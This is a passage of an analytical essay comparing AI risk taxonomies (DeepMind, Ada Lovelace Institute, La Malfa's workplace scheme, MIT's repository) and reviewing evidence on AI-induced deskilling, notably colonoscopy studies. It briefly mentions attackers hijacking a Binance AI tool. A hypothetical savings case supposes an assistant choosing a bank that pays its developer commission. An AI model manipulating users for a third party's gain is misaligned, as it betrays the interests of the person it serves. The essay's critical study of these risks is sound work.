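Character.AI, a companion service, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its assets included users' conversations. Forty-two attorneys general objected to their sale, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. User data will be included, though the company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of under-18s. Customer records have been transferred in bankruptcies before, but these include things people told a companion, and the users did not choose the company that will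 receive them. So far this is a risk and not a demonstrated harm, because nobody has shown that the buyer will misuse the chats.

The security case involves much more money and a less typical assistant. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's investigation, reported by Futurism in November, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI. The case is decent evidence that an AI system inside a company can give attackers another way in, but because most of the method was old, it only weakly supports the institute's stronger claim that the risks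 are "far greater" than before.

Consent is a further difficulty when assistants act for people. After talks with firms, the DRCF noted that an agent's authority can become unclear as it keeps working long after the user's first instruction. One suggestion is to have each permission expire, so that an agent looking for a mortgage loses its authority when that task is over. This would limit what the agent can do later but would not erase what it has already learned about the user's finances.

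### What the public thinks

The institute's largest source on public opinion, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), covers AI in general. The institute worked on it with the Alan Turing Institute and asked about eight uses of AI, including large language models and mental health chatbots. NatCen, a social research organisation, surveyed UK adults in November 2024 through a probability-based panel, which is generally more reliable than a poll of volunteers. About 40% had used a large language model. Two-thirds said they had experienced harms such as false information, financial fraud or deepfakes, according to ITI's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025).

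That last figure is weak evidence about assistants, because it includes anyone who has seen a deepfake, even if they have never used an assistant. Surveys also miss harms that people do not notice, and the institute's list includes influence that is hard to detect.

Other surveys give a better idea of how many people are exposed. Ipsos (2025) polled 2,189 British adults aged 16 to 75 online in July 2025 and found that 18% had used AI for advice on personal problems, 11% as a companion or someone to talk to, and 9% as they would use a therapist or counsellor. Seventy per cent had done none of the things the survey listed or didn't know. Across the population, 9% would amount to millions of people.

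On the economy, the public's view seems closer to the institute's than to the developers'. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. These responses don't show whether productivity is rising.

In polling the institute released in December 2025, 89% of respondents supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, TechRound reported, and only 44% trusted tech companies (*Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies*, 2025). Support for a regulator is broad, but its supporters may still disagree about what it should forbid a companion app to do.

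### Recommendations in 2026

The institute had not settled on remedies when the legal analysis appeared. According to Wiggin, it planned to develop concrete recommendations with others over the following months. In May 2026 it published *Measuring Up*, a report on AI in public services more broadly. In it, the institute warned that the government lacks ways to tell whether its oversight of AI is working, as Horton (2026) wrote in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*.

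Parliament has gone further on liability. Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director of law and policy, gave evidence to a parliamentary session on AI and human rights. The Joint Committee on Human Rights then published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September. The committee objected that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though these organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to prevent harm. An advice centre running an assistant on a large company's model would be in that position.

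The committee made 20 recommendations, and the government had two months to respond. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers, and a ban on emotion inference. The ban could conflict with one of the institute's concerns. A wellbeing assistant has to recognise that a user is deteriorating before it can direct them to professional help, and a broadly worded ban might prohibit it from checking.

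## A 2026 taxonomy of workplace risks built from generated scenarios

Gabriel and colleagues and the Ada Lovelace Institute both began with dangers that specialists foresaw, then looked for settings where they might arise. The taxonomy that La Malfa and colleagues published in August 2026 instead starts with an inventory of what people do at work and a language model's scenarios of how AI agents could go wrong there. It includes mundane failures that the other two mostly omit, such as disrupted operations and bad management decisions. It barely covers politics and markets, more because of its method than because of the risks themselves.

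### From job tasks to scenarios

The tasks come from O*NET, a US database that describes each occupation in short statements of what its workers do. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) had already cut O*NET's 18,796 statements to 2,131, keeping tasks that people do more than monthly and that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged they could finish on a computer. La Malfa and colleagues used 2,078 tasks from 209 job roles. The filter makes sense for a study of digital agents, but it excludes procedures that someone performs only twice a year. Workers presumably most want help with such infrequent tasks and are least able to check that help.

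The researchers then built a framework from the literature on AI agents. It describes a workplace in terms of agents, their goals and their environment, and it allows for harm from interactions among these even when none of them has malfunctioned. For each task, the researchers gave the framework to a small model that OpenAI released in 2024 and asked for up to five risk scenarios, a cap meant to keep out far-fetched cases. The model produced 8,356 scenarios, or about four per task. Each has labels for severity, from minimal to critical, and deployment mode, either automation or augmentation.

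The researchers built their categories by extending the taxonomy in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which was derived from 499 publicly reported incidents. GPT-4o mini matched each generated scenario to the closest category in that taxonomy or marked it as unmatched. The researchers then looked for themes among the unmatched scenarios. They added each theme as a sub-category if it fitted an existing category, or as a new category if it didn't.

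They also put 233 real cases through the same process by hand. Of these, 222 were workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 were failures from a recent study of how agents behave. The taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 sub-categories, in four groups covering people, organisations, society and how the agent carries out its task. In a small test, workers found it slightly easier to use than the taxonomy it extends.

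A single job task can fall into several categories, depending on the scenario the model generates and how the employer uses the agent. For example, acute care nurses diagnose conditions that could rapidly become dangerous. Suppose the agent mistakes early sepsis for a drug reaction and the nurse accepts its suggestion. This is augmentation, because the nurse is still doing the diagnosing, and it is classed as an erroneous agent action, in the sub-category for erroneous interpretation. In another scenario, the agent might be right for a year, until the nurse no longer forms a view before reading its suggestion. This is human capability erosion, in the sub-category for decision and oversight, even though nobody has made an error yet. If the hospital had handed the diagnosis over entirely and the agent stopped working overnight, the scenario would count as automation and as an operational failure.

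### What the scenarios contain

| Category | Scenarios | Share of total | AI assists a worker | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous agent actions | 2,558 | 30.6% | 69% | 88% |
| Human capability erosion | 1,782 | 21.3% | 97% | 21% |
| Operational failures | 744 | 8.9% | 17% | 60% |
| Defective agent outputs | 666 | 8.0% | 57% | 35% |
| Reputational risks | 518 | 6.2% | 28% | 55% |
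| Financial losses | 485 | 5.8% | 9% | 70% |
| Physical risks | 467 | 5.6% | 32% | 91% |
| Discriminatory agent outcomes | 350 | 4.2% | 26% | 89% |
| Psychological and social risks | 339 | 4.1% | 88% | 25% |
| Strategic management failures | 293 | 3.5% | 19% | 71% |
| Employment displacement | 82 | 1.0% | 1% | 93% |
| Societal functioning risks | 34 | 0.4% | 12% | 92% |
| Environmental and ecosystem risks | 30 | 0.4% | 3% | 84% |
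| Manipulative agent behaviour | 8 | 0.1% | 38% | 50% |
| Geopolitical and security risks | 0 | 0% | – | – |

The largest category, erroneous agent actions, covers scenarios in which an agent mishandles data, misreads a situation, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly. Misreading accounts for 1,158 of these scenarios and bad recommendations for 946. Fabrication, the best-known chatbot failing, appears in only 57 scenarios, which fall under defective outputs. Erroneous actions include the largest number of severe scenarios, but the proportion that are severe is higher for physical risks and for job displacement. La Malfa and colleagues' description of erroneous actions as having the highest concentration of severe risks is therefore true only of the number of scenarios.

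The paper also argues that these errors arise between the agent and the human, not inside the model, because a person is usually present and acts on the flawed answer. The data support a weaker version of this claim, since the paper's own labels place 45% of the erroneous actions at the level of technical capability and 51% at the level of human interaction. The published figures also imply that about 57% of all the scenarios involve augmentation, so the 69% for these errors is only moderately higher than one would expect. An agent that misreads a patient's chart has made a technical mistake, even if a person then acts on it. Still, the paper is right that better models won't be enough if workers accept confident answers without checking them.

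About four-fifths of the human capability erosion category, 1,420 scenarios, involves workers who stop questioning or independently judging what the agent produces. Loss of a manual skill makes up a much smaller part. Human factors researchers have warned since at least 1983 that people's skills lapse when they use reliable systems. According to the paper, today's agents may speed this up because they propose next steps without waiting for a request.

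The paper argues that augmentation is not inherently safe, citing the finding that 97% of these scenarios arise under it, but much of that finding follows from the definitions. A worker can stop checking an agent's output only if there is still a worker in the process. When an agent takes over a task completely, the person who used to do it also loses practice, but that scenario is more likely to be classified as displacement or operational failure. For the same reason, the finding that 99% of job displacement scenarios involve automation is close to a tautology. The argument about augmentation holds without the percentage, because it requires only a credible account of how a person who nominally supervises an agent could stop doing so.

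Of the capability erosion scenarios, 79% are labelled "limited" in severity. This could mislead an organisation that deals with the most severe risks first. Each scenario describes one job task, so its label doesn't reflect the combined harm when the same erosion affects many workers. A decline in judgement is a limited problem in one nurse but a serious one if it affects every nurse in a hospital.

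### Separate safeguards for assisting and replacing

Where agents replace workers, the scenarios mostly describe losses to the organisation. Automation accounts for 91% of the financial losses, 83% of the operational failures and 72% of the reputational risks. La Malfa and colleagues expect such failures to be fast, visible and expensive. Where agents assist, the harm falls more on the worker and builds up slowly. They conclude that a single set of rules can't cover both, and they propose:

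- for automation, hard fail-safes that stop the agent, clear audit trails of what it did, and set procedures for responding to incidents;
- for augmentation, a protected right for workers to override the agent, regular assessments of their skills, and workflows redesigned so that they do more than approve recommendations.

A second set of controls follows the three levels at which risks arise. At the capability level, organisations would test how an agent handles partial information, how it behaves when the measure it optimises is a poor proxy for the real aim, and whether several agents can coordinate. At the level of human interaction, they would train staff on who is responsible for what, give them channels to contest an agent's decisions, and act to reduce overreliance. At the systemic level, they would monitor slower changes, including deskilling, shifts in bargaining power between workers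 and employers, and the spread of unsafe practices through an industry.

The split between the two modes is sensible because they need different safeguards. An audit trail will show that a nurse approved 400 suggestions but not whether the nurse thought about any of them, and a skills assessment is no use for a task that nobody does any more. But an organisation may not be able to tell which mode it is in. The paper describes automation and augmentation as ends of a continuum and many real deployments as hybrids. A process can also drift into automation once a busy reviewer begins to approve everything. Organisations would do better to use the fail-safes and audit trails for augmented tasks too, at least where a mistake could injure someone, and to add the safeguards for augmentation to these.

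Some of the proposals would also be quite burdensome. A skills assessment, for example, has to test people without the agent, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. La Malfa and colleagues did not test whether any of the safeguards work, so the list is best read as reasonable starting points.

### What the percentages measure

La Malfa and colleagues warn that these percentages are not estimates of how often harms occur, since the mix may reflect the tasks they selected, the wording of the prompt and the model they used. Someone who sees "erroneous actions make up 30.6% of risks" quoted without this warning could easily mistake it for a measurement of workplaces.

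Societal risks, the clearest example, make up 0.4% of the scenarios. The paper attributes this to asking the model about one task at a time. A model asked what could go wrong when an accountant reconciles a ledger is unlikely to mention harm to democracy.

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) studied four uses of AI in personal life: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app for arranging an assisted death. Their prompts followed the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which participants start with an invention and repeatedly ask what would happen next. A language model listed the immediate consequences, then the consequences of those, and in a third round the effects on society. Human experts judged 93% of the resulting risks to be systemic.

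Comparing 93% with 0.4% exaggerates the contrast, because the two studies covered different subjects and "societal functioning" is a narrower category than "systemic". By the workplace study's labels, about 16% of its scenarios arise at the systemic level, though nearly half of those concern an employer's money or reputation. The gap is still large because one prompt asked for society-wide effects and the other did not. The instructions also affect tone. In a pilot where Fröhling and colleagues gave the model no particular attitude to AI, over 90% of the third-round consequences were risks rather than benefits, so they assigned it six attitudes ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic.

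The choice of model may matter less. When Fröhling and colleagues compared three models, GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run and the other two just over 80. But social consequences dominated for all three, and environmental ones were almost absent. This suggests that repeating the workplace study with a stronger model would produce more scenarios but might not correct the imbalance, although nobody seems to have tried it.

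Counts of real incidents aren't reliable either. Li and colleagues warn that their 499 cases probably don't represent the true frequency of harms, because of bias in what people report. The databases they used also define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include harms that accumulate over months or years, such as the gradual loss of critical thinking. Generated scenarios can include these harms.

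Generated scenarios can also miss risks that appear in real cases. The taxonomy's fifteenth category, geopolitical and security risks, came entirely from the 233 real incidents and failures. None of the model's 8,356 scenarios belonged there. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was a common cause of reported harm, and a prompt built around an employee doing their job presumably makes a model less likely to generate scenarios about criminals or hostile states. Anyone using generated scenarios to build a checklist should therefore compare it with incident records before relying on it.

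### What the workers' ratings can confirm

La Malfa and colleagues asked 45 workers in ten job roles to assess scenarios about their own occupation. On average, the workers rated the scenarios 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for connection to the task. These ratings are useful evidence because people who do a job know whether a task is realistic and whether an agent's mistake would matter. The workers would probably have given lower ratings if the generated scenarios had misrepresented their work.

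The 450 assessments covered only about 100 different scenarios, just over 1% of the total, because workers in the same role all rated the same ten. The researchers therefore had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate all 8,356, and it gave an average of 4.81 for plausibility. They then checked a sample of 370 with GPT-4o, and the two models agreed on whether a scenario was plausible, neutral or implausible 98.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that either model can recognise a bad scenario, since two models that call nearly everything plausible would nearly always agree.

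The ratings also don't cover severity or deployment mode, the labels behind the main findings. The workers and the models scored ten other qualities, including usefulness, detail and originality. A worker who found a scenario plausible was not confirming that the harm was "high", or that it would arise when the agent assists someone rather than replaces them.

Above all, plausible events may be rare. Fröhling and colleagues' experts rated plausibility on the same five-point scale, and their averages for the four uses of AI all fell between 3.73 and 3.81. Companion chatbots are already widely used, while the assisted-death app existed only as a concept. If ratings barely differ between these two, they can't show which of two workplace harms is more common. They mostly reflect whether a story is coherent, and language models are good at writing coherent stories.

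Rating the items on a list doesn't reveal what is missing from it either. Fröhling and colleagues also interviewed seven specialists about the three less established products and asked them directly which risks were missing. The specialists added 19. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming them, and whether the school or the police would hear of it. The specialists rejected some of the risks the model had generated, for instance because a data breach could happen with any AI system, or because blaming griefbots for a collapse in social cohesion was far-fetched.

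Workers could do the same for the workplace taxonomy, and La Malfa and colleagues recommend involving them in further validation, alongside field studies. Their input is more limited for capability erosion, because a nurse who has stopped noticing an agent's mistakes will struggle to report that loss of skill.

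## How the classifications compare on the same event

Suppose a woman with £20,000 in savings asks her assistant to find a better account. The assistant moves the money to the first one it finds, which pays 3.5% interest. Another bank pays 4.5%, so she misses out on about £200 a year. The bank it chose pays the assistant's developer a commission for each new customer. She used to compare accounts every January, but for the past three years she has left this to the assistant.

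This invented event is a useful test because its problems are hard to see. It includes a poor choice, a conflict of interest, a lapsed habit and a rival bank that lost a customer despite its better offer. Yet the transfer goes through, she earns more interest than before, and she will probably never hear of the other bank.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is much broader than the three schemes covered so far. It is a database of risks that researchers extracted from other people's frameworks. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched seven preprint servers and an index of academic papers, followed citations forwards and backwards, and asked experts what they had missed. They found 43 frameworks for the first version.

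The AI Risk Repository sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It started from an existing six-area classification of language model risks and changed it wherever a risk did not fit. Some entries described causes rather than harms, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, so the repository adds a second classification. This one records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

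The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the current edition, Version 4, on 4 December 2025. This version added nine frameworks, including the generative AI taxonomy that La Malfa and colleagues extended. The journal version of the paper, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), gives a total of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

When the repository held 65 frameworks, the average framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains. The DeepMind paper covered 19, more than any other. Yet the repository, like the DeepMind paper, has no category for market distortion or professional standards. One reason may be that Slattery and colleagues excluded frameworks that dealt with a single sector or a single kind of risk. That rule is sensible for a general catalogue, but it excludes the documents most likely to discuss banking or the licensing of lawyers.

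### Where the savings transfer falls

The table uses the subdomain definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* for its last row.

| Scheme | Where the event falls | What the scheme leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues (DeepMind) | Manipulation, undue trust or conflict with the user's interests; hindered self-actualisation for the lapsed habit | Who is liable; the rival bank, except under conflict with society's interests |
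| Ada Lovelace Institute | Distorted markets; deskilling; uncertain standards and liability | The assistant's mistake in stopping too early, unless it counts as a worse service |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Erroneous agent actions; human capability erosion; financial losses | The rival bank; strictly, anyone who is not at work |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy; lack of capability or robustness | Distorted competition; professional duties, except loosely under governance failure |

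All four schemes can classify the woman's lapsed habit. They differ most over the bank with the better offer, which only the institute's list covers directly. If many assistants behaved this way, banks would have a reason to spend money on commissions instead of interest, and savers who had never used an assistant would lose too. Someone using any of the other three lists could easily record the £200 and miss this wider effect.

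The workplace taxonomy fits better if the saver is a company treasurer moving spare cash, but the case is still unusual because the assistant moves the money by itself. That is automation, while nearly all of that study's capability erosion scenarios involve augmentation. A company that looked for lost skills only where AI assists people could therefore easily overlook a treasurer who had stopped checking.

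The story also leaves out whether the commission influenced the choice. If the developer ranks paying banks first, the event is manipulation, and under MIT's causal scheme a human caused it intentionally. If the assistant stopped at the first result and the commission was a coincidence, the event is an error that an AI caused unintentionally. The woman loses £200 either way, and a journalist reporting the case might not be able to find out which it was. The causal scheme has an "other" label for such gaps, and in the 2025 count Slattery and colleagues used it for the intent behind 31% of the risks they collected.

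### Whether people agree on the labels

So far one person has done all the sorting, but a classification meant for counting incidents has to give similar results when different people use it. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, built agreement checks into their design process. Their volunteer working group included journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, and drew on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, a public record of harm from AI and algorithms. Their taxonomy has nine types of harm, such as psychological and financial, divided into 69 specific harms.

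Annotators can give one event several labels and mark each harm as actual or potential. For the savings transfer, they could record the lost interest as an actual financial loss, and manipulation as a potential harm if the reports suggest that the commission played a part.

Between February and April 2024, the group produced over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. For each incident, their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Where annotators disagreed, the group revised the definitions and tried again.

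The main text reports no overall alpha, so it is hard to say how far the annotators agreed. Abercrombie and colleagues say only that they expect the average to rise towards 1 as the definitions improve, without ever reaching it. A high score would also have been weak evidence of clarity, because the annotators belonged to the group that wrote the definitions, and nobody outside that group had yet tested the definitions.

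MIT's incident tracker uses a language model instead of human annotators to label reports from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the model's labels match the expert consensus about as well as two experts' labels match each other. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for an expert, but if experts often disagree about cases like the savings transfer, its labels for those cases will be unreliable too.

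### A comparison with ten other classifications

La Malfa and colleagues compared their 15 categories with ten earlier classifications, including MIT's. They recorded whether each category had a full match, a partial match or no match in each earlier classification. Discriminatory outcomes had a full match in nine of the ten, and physical risks in seven. Erroneous agent actions had a full match in only two, and operational failures and strategic management failures had none. The researchers conclude that earlier classifications were not designed for the risks of putting agents into workplaces.

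That seems right, but the comparison started from La Malfa and colleagues' own categories, so it could only find gaps in other people's schemes. A scheme that covered market distortion thoroughly would have got no credit for it. Neither DeepMind's list nor the Ada Lovelace Institute's was among the ten compared.

They also measured the overlap in wording and meaning between their category definitions and found little. This is a useful check for duplicates, but two people could still file the same event in different places, because a single event can fit two very different definitions, as the savings transfer does.

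### The test with 26 workers

The same researchers asked 26 workers from software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance to try three taxonomies: the workplace one, the generative AI one by Li and colleagues, and MIT's. Each worker classified five scenarios under all three, which gave 130 classifications per taxonomy. The workers saw the taxonomies in random order and under neutral names.

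The workplace taxonomy won 54 of its 130 direct comparisons with Li and colleagues' taxonomy, lost 30 and tied 46. La Malfa and colleagues report this as a 64% preference, which excludes the ties; with ties included, it won 42%. Its average ease-of-use score was 5.75 out of 7, against 5.46. Classification success rates were almost identical, at about 127 of 130 scenarios for the workplace taxonomy and 125 and 126 for the other two.

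La Malfa and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in ease of use (p = 0.027). But their test treats the 130 ratings as independent, and they almost certainly aren't. A worker who likes the layout of one taxonomy will probably rate it higher all five times, so the fifth rating adds less information than a rating from a new person would.

A standard correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's ratings (here, between the differences in the scores a worker gives the two taxonomies). With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 130 ratings count as about 43 independent ones, and the p-value rises to roughly 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.07 would raise it just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Averaging each worker's five ratings and comparing the 26 averages would have been safer.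 The workplace taxonomy may still be slightly easier to use, but this test is weak evidence of that.

Workers using MIT's scheme put 52% of their choices into one of its seven domains, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". La Malfa and colleagues therefore left it out of the direct comparisons, arguing that the scheme looked easy to use only because so much fitted under one heading. A family doctor in the study gave the example of a wrong prescription, where the workplace taxonomy captured the danger to the patient while MIT's emphasised the technical failure.

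The test favoured the workplace taxonomy somewhat, since all the scenarios were about agents at work. But a hospital would have the same difficulty. If half its incidents went under one heading, managers could not tell from the totals whether to retrain staff or replace the software.

### Risks with a category but little research

A risk can appear in taxonomies but receive little study. In the 2025 count, 32% of the frameworks in MIT's repository mentioned overreliance and unsafe use. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for related work at the leading technical AI conferences by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, over 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 concerned threats to cognitive and mental health. In the proceedings from 2022 to 2025, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

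These counts are approximate. The search terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so the search could have missed a paper on how students learn with AI. The researchers also had too many papers to check the results by hand. Much of the research on lost skills appears in other places, such as medical and management journals. The counts are therefore good evidence of what technical AI researchers pay attention to, but not of how much is known about deskilling.

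Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar neglect in the documents that seven leading developers published about their models. They suggest several reasons, including commercial incentives and the difficulty of measurement, but present these as their own interpretation. The difficulty of measurement fits the savings case well, because no single reply from the assistant would show that the woman had stopped comparing accounts.

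### Choosing a classification for a purpose

Slattery and colleagues criticise existing taxonomies for failing to meet three standard criteria: categories should not overlap, should together cover every risk, and should be few. Meeting all three at once is hard, and how much each matters depends on what the taxonomy is for.

Coverage matters most in a pre-launch checklist, because a team whose checklist has no heading for commissions may never discuss them. DeepMind's list is a good starting point if the team adds markets and professional duties from the institute's list. An employer auditing its own agents would do better with the workplace taxonomy, whose categories are things a manager can act on.

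Counting incidents is more demanding because people who did not write the definitions must apply them consistently. The categories can overlap if annotators may choose several, as in Abercrombie and colleagues' scheme. None of the studies described here provides good evidence that annotators apply the definitions consistently, so comparisons of totals between categories deserve little weight for now.

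Lawmakers may need a narrow scheme. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) follows the EU AI Act's definition of a systemic risk as a large-scale threat that can affect a whole society or economy. It draws 13 categories from 86 papers. One saver losing £200 would not qualify, but the same practice across millions of accounts might. A consumer protection agency would need a scheme that covers single cases, because complaints usually arrive one at a time.

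Whatever scheme an organisation uses, it should keep the label together with a description of the event, including who was paid and what the user was told. If an investigator later established that the commission had determined the choice of bank, the organisation could reclassify the case from error to manipulation.

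## Loss of skill: the Polish colonoscopy study and controlled trials

About a fifth of the workplace scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues generated were about loss of capability, but a generated scenario can't show that anyone has become worse at their job. To show that, researchers have to test people working without the AI, and such tests are recent. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 papers that dealt directly with deskilling among doctors. Six reported interviews about attitudes and expectations, and the other 16 were reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

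### Three kinds of loss and how to test for them

Natali and colleagues distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill, from upskilling inhibition, which keeps people from acquiring one. They see upskilling inhibition as a threat especially to medical trainees, who normally learn by taking on harder cases under supervision. If software supplies the answer each time, a trainee may never learn to make the diagnosis.

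People may also lose the ability to oversee an AI system. Natali and colleagues discuss this as the "second singularity", the psychologist Gary Klein's term for a point at which people have handed over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Oversight is related to skill but distinct from it, since a doctor might diagnose well alone and still approve a wrong suggestion because it was presented confidently.

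To detect deskilling, researchers need to test experienced people without the AI before and after a period of using it, preferably alongside a similar group that never used it. That design doesn't work for upskilling inhibition, because beginners have no earlier skill level to compare against. Researchers can instead randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it. To measure oversight, they would have to leave the AI on, plant errors in its output and count how many people notice them. Most of the good evidence so far comes from tests with the AI switched off.

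### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps, some of which are adenomas that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so the rate is an unusually good measure of a professional skill.

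In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The detector analyses the camera's images and marks suspected polyps on the screen. It doesn't converse, adapt to the doctor or carry out tasks, so it is not an advanced AI assistant under either leading definition. But like an assistant, it does part of an expert's work while the expert remains in charge.

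The clinics were part of a larger trial in which the detector came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the detector arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after it arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

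| Period | Detector | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detector arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. At their earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

The harm to those patients is less clear. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate in both periods, about 0.06 per examination. They found six cancers before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for the study to rule out a real change, but the results suggest that the doctors mostly missed smaller or less dangerous growths.

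### Other explanations for the fall

The later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, which would lower the rate. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimate, so those differences don't explain the fall, but others might. The clinics did not record the reason for the examination in 37% of cases. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. If those patients were less likely to have adenomas, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors worked as before.

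Workload is a more serious problem. The clinics did 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the detector on. Doctors who are hurried or tired may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took.

The figures for days when the detector was on make this explanation more credible. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20%. A similar increase would have taken the clinics' original rate of 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate with the detector on was only 25.3%. Something may have lowered detection on all days. This could be deskilling, if the doctors had stopped searching carefully in general, but it could also be a heavier workload or a change in patients. Data from clinics without a detector during the same months would have helped to separate these possibilities,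 but the study included no such clinics.

Budzyń and colleagues thought it unlikely that the skills of such experienced doctors would have changed anyway over a few months, which seems right. But the short period also makes it hard to believe that the doctors lost skill through lack of practice. They still did 648 of the counted examinations unaided after the detector was introduced, compared with 795 before. If the detector did cause the fall, a change in attention is a more plausible explanation, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. Patients examined without AI would be just as badly off, but the problem should be easier to reverse.

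The fall was also concentrated at two of the four clinics and among the women doctors. Based on the published counts, the rate at the two clinics that started highest dropped from 34.6% to 24.6%, while the rate at the other two went from 22.3% to 19.7%. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good spell to be followed by an ordinary one. This could explain why the best clinics fell furthest, but it would explain the overall fall only if the combined rate of all four clinics had been unusually high by chance that autumn. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men only from 25.2% to 22.4%. With so few doctors, changes in the work of a handful could account for much of the result.

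### Replies and later studies

The journal printed three letters about the study. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted that performance had fallen but denied that this was a reason to retreat from AI. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that the field needed high-quality trials to determine whether the effect was real.

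Two longer studies have found no such effect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, after it put detectors in half its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in the rooms without a detector, and the others stayed about the same.

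Three years is a much better test of lasting deskilling than three months. However, doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a modest loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the results, also noted that the research team included people who had developed the detector.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Norway in which 13 doctors worked without a detector, then with one, then without it again. Across 5,013 examinations, the study measured the rate at which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the detector was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%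 with the detector, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

This is good evidence against a large lasting loss, but it doesn't exclude a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues think their result may be compatible with the Polish one. They tested doctors who no longer had the detector, while the Polish doctors were still using one on other days, so the effect may be temporary. The studies' different measures could also explain some of the difference in results. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small adenomas, a count of polyps above 5 millimetres would barely change.

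*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. It is plausible that doctors who switch between aided and unaided work become temporarily less vigilant, but nobody has yet shown that AI causes experienced doctors to lose a skill permanently.

### Trials of learning with an assistant

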